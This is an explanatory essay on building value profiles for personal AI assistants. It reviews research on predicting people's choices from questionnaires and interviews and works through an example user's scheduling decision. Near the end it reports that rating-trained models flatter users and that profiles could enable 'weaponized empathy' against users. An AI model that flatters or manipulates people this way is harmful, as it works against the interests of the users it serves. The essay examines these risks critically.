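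People's value scores match even their hypothetical choices only loosely. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had 47 people fill in a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then respond to about 110 everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts by choosing among actions that each expressed a different value. Scores and choices correlated at about 0.4, but this figure appears to compare the group's average scores with its average choices, so it is little help in judging how well one person's scores predict that person's choices. Participants also gave the same answer to only 69% of the dilemmas they saw twice in one sitting, and no profile can predict their choices much more accurately than that.

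A model may also fail to use the profile it is given. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) collected people's choices between two actions in moral dilemmas, in six languages. It then tested how well three language models could predict the choices from scores on a moral questionnaire, scores on a cultural questionnaire, a self-description in the person's own words, or a few earlier choices. The moral scores helped most, followed closely by the self-descriptions, but the predictions were not significantly better than chance. The largest models had only eight billion parameters, so a current assistant might do better.

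Longer records have produced better predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 US adults talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. People often quote the early result as 85% accuracy, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. On the same scale, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83% for interviews and 86% for interviews plus surveys.

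Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and added agents built from survey answers. These are the raw results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
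| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews and surveys did equally well, and together they closed 65% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency (12.4 / 19.1). The surveys had an advantage because they included other questions from the questionnaire the model had to predict. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a similar result on a different test, where agents built from more than 500 survey answers per person reached 87.7% of people's own consistency, compared with about 87% for the interview agents here (69.4 / 79.5).

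The advantage disappeared in five economic games played for real money, such as dividing a sum with another player. Agents given interviews or surveys predicted people's choices no better than agents given only demographics. This result matters more to Maya than the survey scores do, because her assistant has to help with decisions that have consequences.

A profile can be much shorter than a transcript. When Park and colleagues reduced each interview to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a summary did worse than the full answers for people with 500 survey answers each. The paper suggests that a record's organisation matters as well as its length, and tests a profile with separate parts for someone's background, way of deciding, and priorities.

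### Own words or a fixed list

None of these studies isolates what an assistant gains from having a person's values described in that person's own terms. Kumar and Jurgens came closest by comparing questionnaire scores and self-descriptions for the same people and the same choices, but the comparison can't show which is better when both predict at about the level of chance. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews and surveys differed in subject and length as well as in wording, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the other two.

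Some results suggest that the gain may be small for ordinary opinions. On two of the four large datasets that Sorensen and colleagues used, sorting everyone into eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as giving each person their own. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that interview transcripts generally improved predictions of how consumers respond to marketing. Interviews led by an AI produced richer answers than static ones but gave no clear predictive advantage.

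A cleaner test would start from one laddering interview. A coder would replace each of Maya's statements with the nearest label from Schwartz's list, and a model would predict her later decisions once from her statements and once from the labels. Because the person, interview and decisions would be the same, a consistent difference in accuracy across many respondents would come from replacing the statements with labels. Some of the decisions should depend on details that general surveys rarely ask about, such as whether a phone may ring on any evening.

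### Answering an evening meeting request

On Monday, a colleague at Maya's current job emails to ask if she can join a call with a bus contractor at 6:30 on Thursday. Maya tells the assistant to reply.

With only her Schwartz scores, the assistant has +1.13 for self-direction in action and +0.80 for dependability. Self-direction is a reason to protect her evening, while dependability may be a reason to take the call, since a colleague is counting on her. An assistant that followed the higher score would decline, but the gap of 0.33 is smaller than the typical error in a single score. The assistant should therefore ask her whether she wants to take the call, which it could have done without a profile.

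With only Maya's ladder, the assistant can see that the call may clash with dinner with her daughter. It also has her words, "If I say I'll be home, I'm home", and a note that she can work late on nights they have agreed in advance. It can check her calendar for a promise about Thursday and draft a reply that suggests four o'clock. But the ladder mentions only her daughter, so if the contractor can't manage any other time, the assistant has no sign that Maya might also hate to let her colleagues down.

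With both, the dependability score is a reason to check before refusing. The score isn't enough to decide, because dependability is part of Schwartz's benevolence, which concerns people one is close to, and Maya may not feel close to this colleague. The assistant should ask, "Have you told your daughter you'll be home on Thursday?" If she has, it drafts a reply that proposes another time and leaves out the reason, which her colleague doesn't need. If she hasn't, it asks whether she wants to take the call, since she still has three days to tell her daughter.

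Whether the assistant should ask depends on how sure it is and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Maya assigns a penalty of 10 to breaking a promise to her daughter, 4 to refusing a call she could have taken, and 1 to answering a question. If p is the chance that she has promised her daughter Thursday, the expected penalty is 10p for accepting the call and 4(1 − p) for refusing it. Accepting is better than asking only if p is below 10%, and refusing is better than asking only if p is above 75%, so the assistant should ask when p is between the two. If her calendar entry for Thursday is "home, promised", it can draft the refusal without asking. It can also ask less often if Maya reads every draft before it goes out, because she can catch its mistakes.

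### Keeping the profile up to date

A month later, Maya tells the assistant to accept every evening call for two weeks because a new timetable is starting. This conflicts with her ladder. The assistant should follow the instruction because it is newer and more specific, but point out the conflict once: "This includes Thursday, when you've promised to be home. Should I keep that free?" It should save the instruction with an end date and leave the ladder unchanged. If it rewrote the ladder, it would keep accepting evening calls after the two weeks ended.

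Some values hold in only one part of life, so the assistant should record what Maya was talking about when she expressed each one. Her rule about being home came from a conversation about her daughter. The assistant can use it for school plays and late trains, but it should ask her before applying it to her brother's loan. It should also date each entry, because Maya's circumstances may change. Her daughter is eight and waits for her at dinner, but at fourteen she may be out with friends.

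The best evidence on how long such a record stays accurate comes from people's preferences about AI, which may be more or less stable than values such as loyalty. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, but 47% chose to edit them. The edits are a reason to ask Maya what she would change in an old entry, because her agreement alone is weak evidence that it is still accurate.

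When the assistant asks about values again should depend more on events than on a fixed schedule. A new job or a move is a good time to ask, since values change more after such events than in quiet years. A run of corrections is also a good reason to ask. If Maya accepts three evening calls in a row that the assistant would have declined, it should ask why. She may care less about free evenings now, or her daughter may have started swimming on Thursdays.

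Acting on a profile can also produce false evidence for it. Suppose Maya would accept three of every ten evening calls if she saw the invitations, but the assistant declines all ten. Software that learns from her calendar finds no evening calls and raises its estimate of how much she values free evenings. Her colleagues stop inviting her, so nothing corrects the estimate. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on personalized systems that shape people's preferences and values instead of adapting to them.

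To avoid this, the assistant should record whether it or Maya made each decision, and learn only from hers. It should also occasionally show her invitations it would have declined and options it would have filtered out. If it hides every job with evening work, her choices among the remaining jobs can't show whether she would accept evening work in exchange for a more interesting job.

### The case for and against personalizing

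Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, set out the case for and against personalization before ChatGPT offered it. They argue that an assistant without personalization is already adapted to somebody. Developers train models on people's judgments of replies, and a few people may supply most of them. In one project, about 20 workers provided 80% of the data. Personalization could also save users effort, make replies more useful and give users more control. Arunasalam and colleagues' tests on everyday tasks support the case for personalization, because models without a profile still made choices about privacy and money that many users wouldn't have made.

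However, Kirk and colleagues warn of dependence on the assistant, the unpaid work of giving feedback, the reinforcement of people's biases, and profiling that reduces people to a type. They also warn that society could become more divided if each person's assistant reflected that person's views. For example, an assistant that profiles Maya as a devoted mother might stop mentioning jobs that involve travel.

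Later experiments support some of these worries better than others. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version kept no information between sessions, one remembered earlier sessions, and one had a summary of a survey that typically took 26 minutes. People felt no closer to the personalized versions and accepted no more impossible suggestions from them, but five days is too short to rule out dependence. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the version that remembered earlier sessions, although their own reports of how much they disclosed showed no such difference.

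The benefits may also be smaller than supporters expect. The people who returned for *PRISM-X* chatted with four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the opening reply of a model with their personal profile in its prompt 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without one. Much of the difference was due to the shorter replies of the model with the profile. Models trained on people's ratings did better, but training on each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to training on everyone's. The profiles contained either demographics or a summary of demographics, stated preferences and past chats, so the study didn't test how well a profile built from ladders would work.

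Kirk and colleagues also found that the models trained on ratings flattered users more, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and that people rated flattering replies higher. The analysis combined the personalized model with the one trained on everyone's ratings, so the more likely cause is training on what people enjoy in the moment, which can happen with or without a personal profile. But a profile helps a model flatter more effectively. An assistant that knows about Maya's daughter can praise almost any decision as good for her family. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people against their interests.

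Asking people directly about their values answers part of the privacy objection. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could create their own profiles, for example through interviews, and so choose what to reveal. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods based on their explicit judgments and stated preferences as more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chats or psychological traits (53). But a ladder with quotations reveals more about Maya's life than her scores do, so the assistant should keep the ladder out of any message or service that needs only the decision.

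Personalization also needs limits that a user can't remove. Kirk and colleagues propose three levels: national or international rules, the provider's restrictions, and the user's preferences within both. Because Maya is loyal to her brother, the assistant might suggest a generous repayment plan, but it shouldn't help him hide money from his creditors.

Flattery is harder to limit with a rule, but a developer can test for it by giving the assistant the same job contract twice, once with Maya's profile and once without. The recommendation may differ, but the description of the pay, the hours and the notice period should stay the same.
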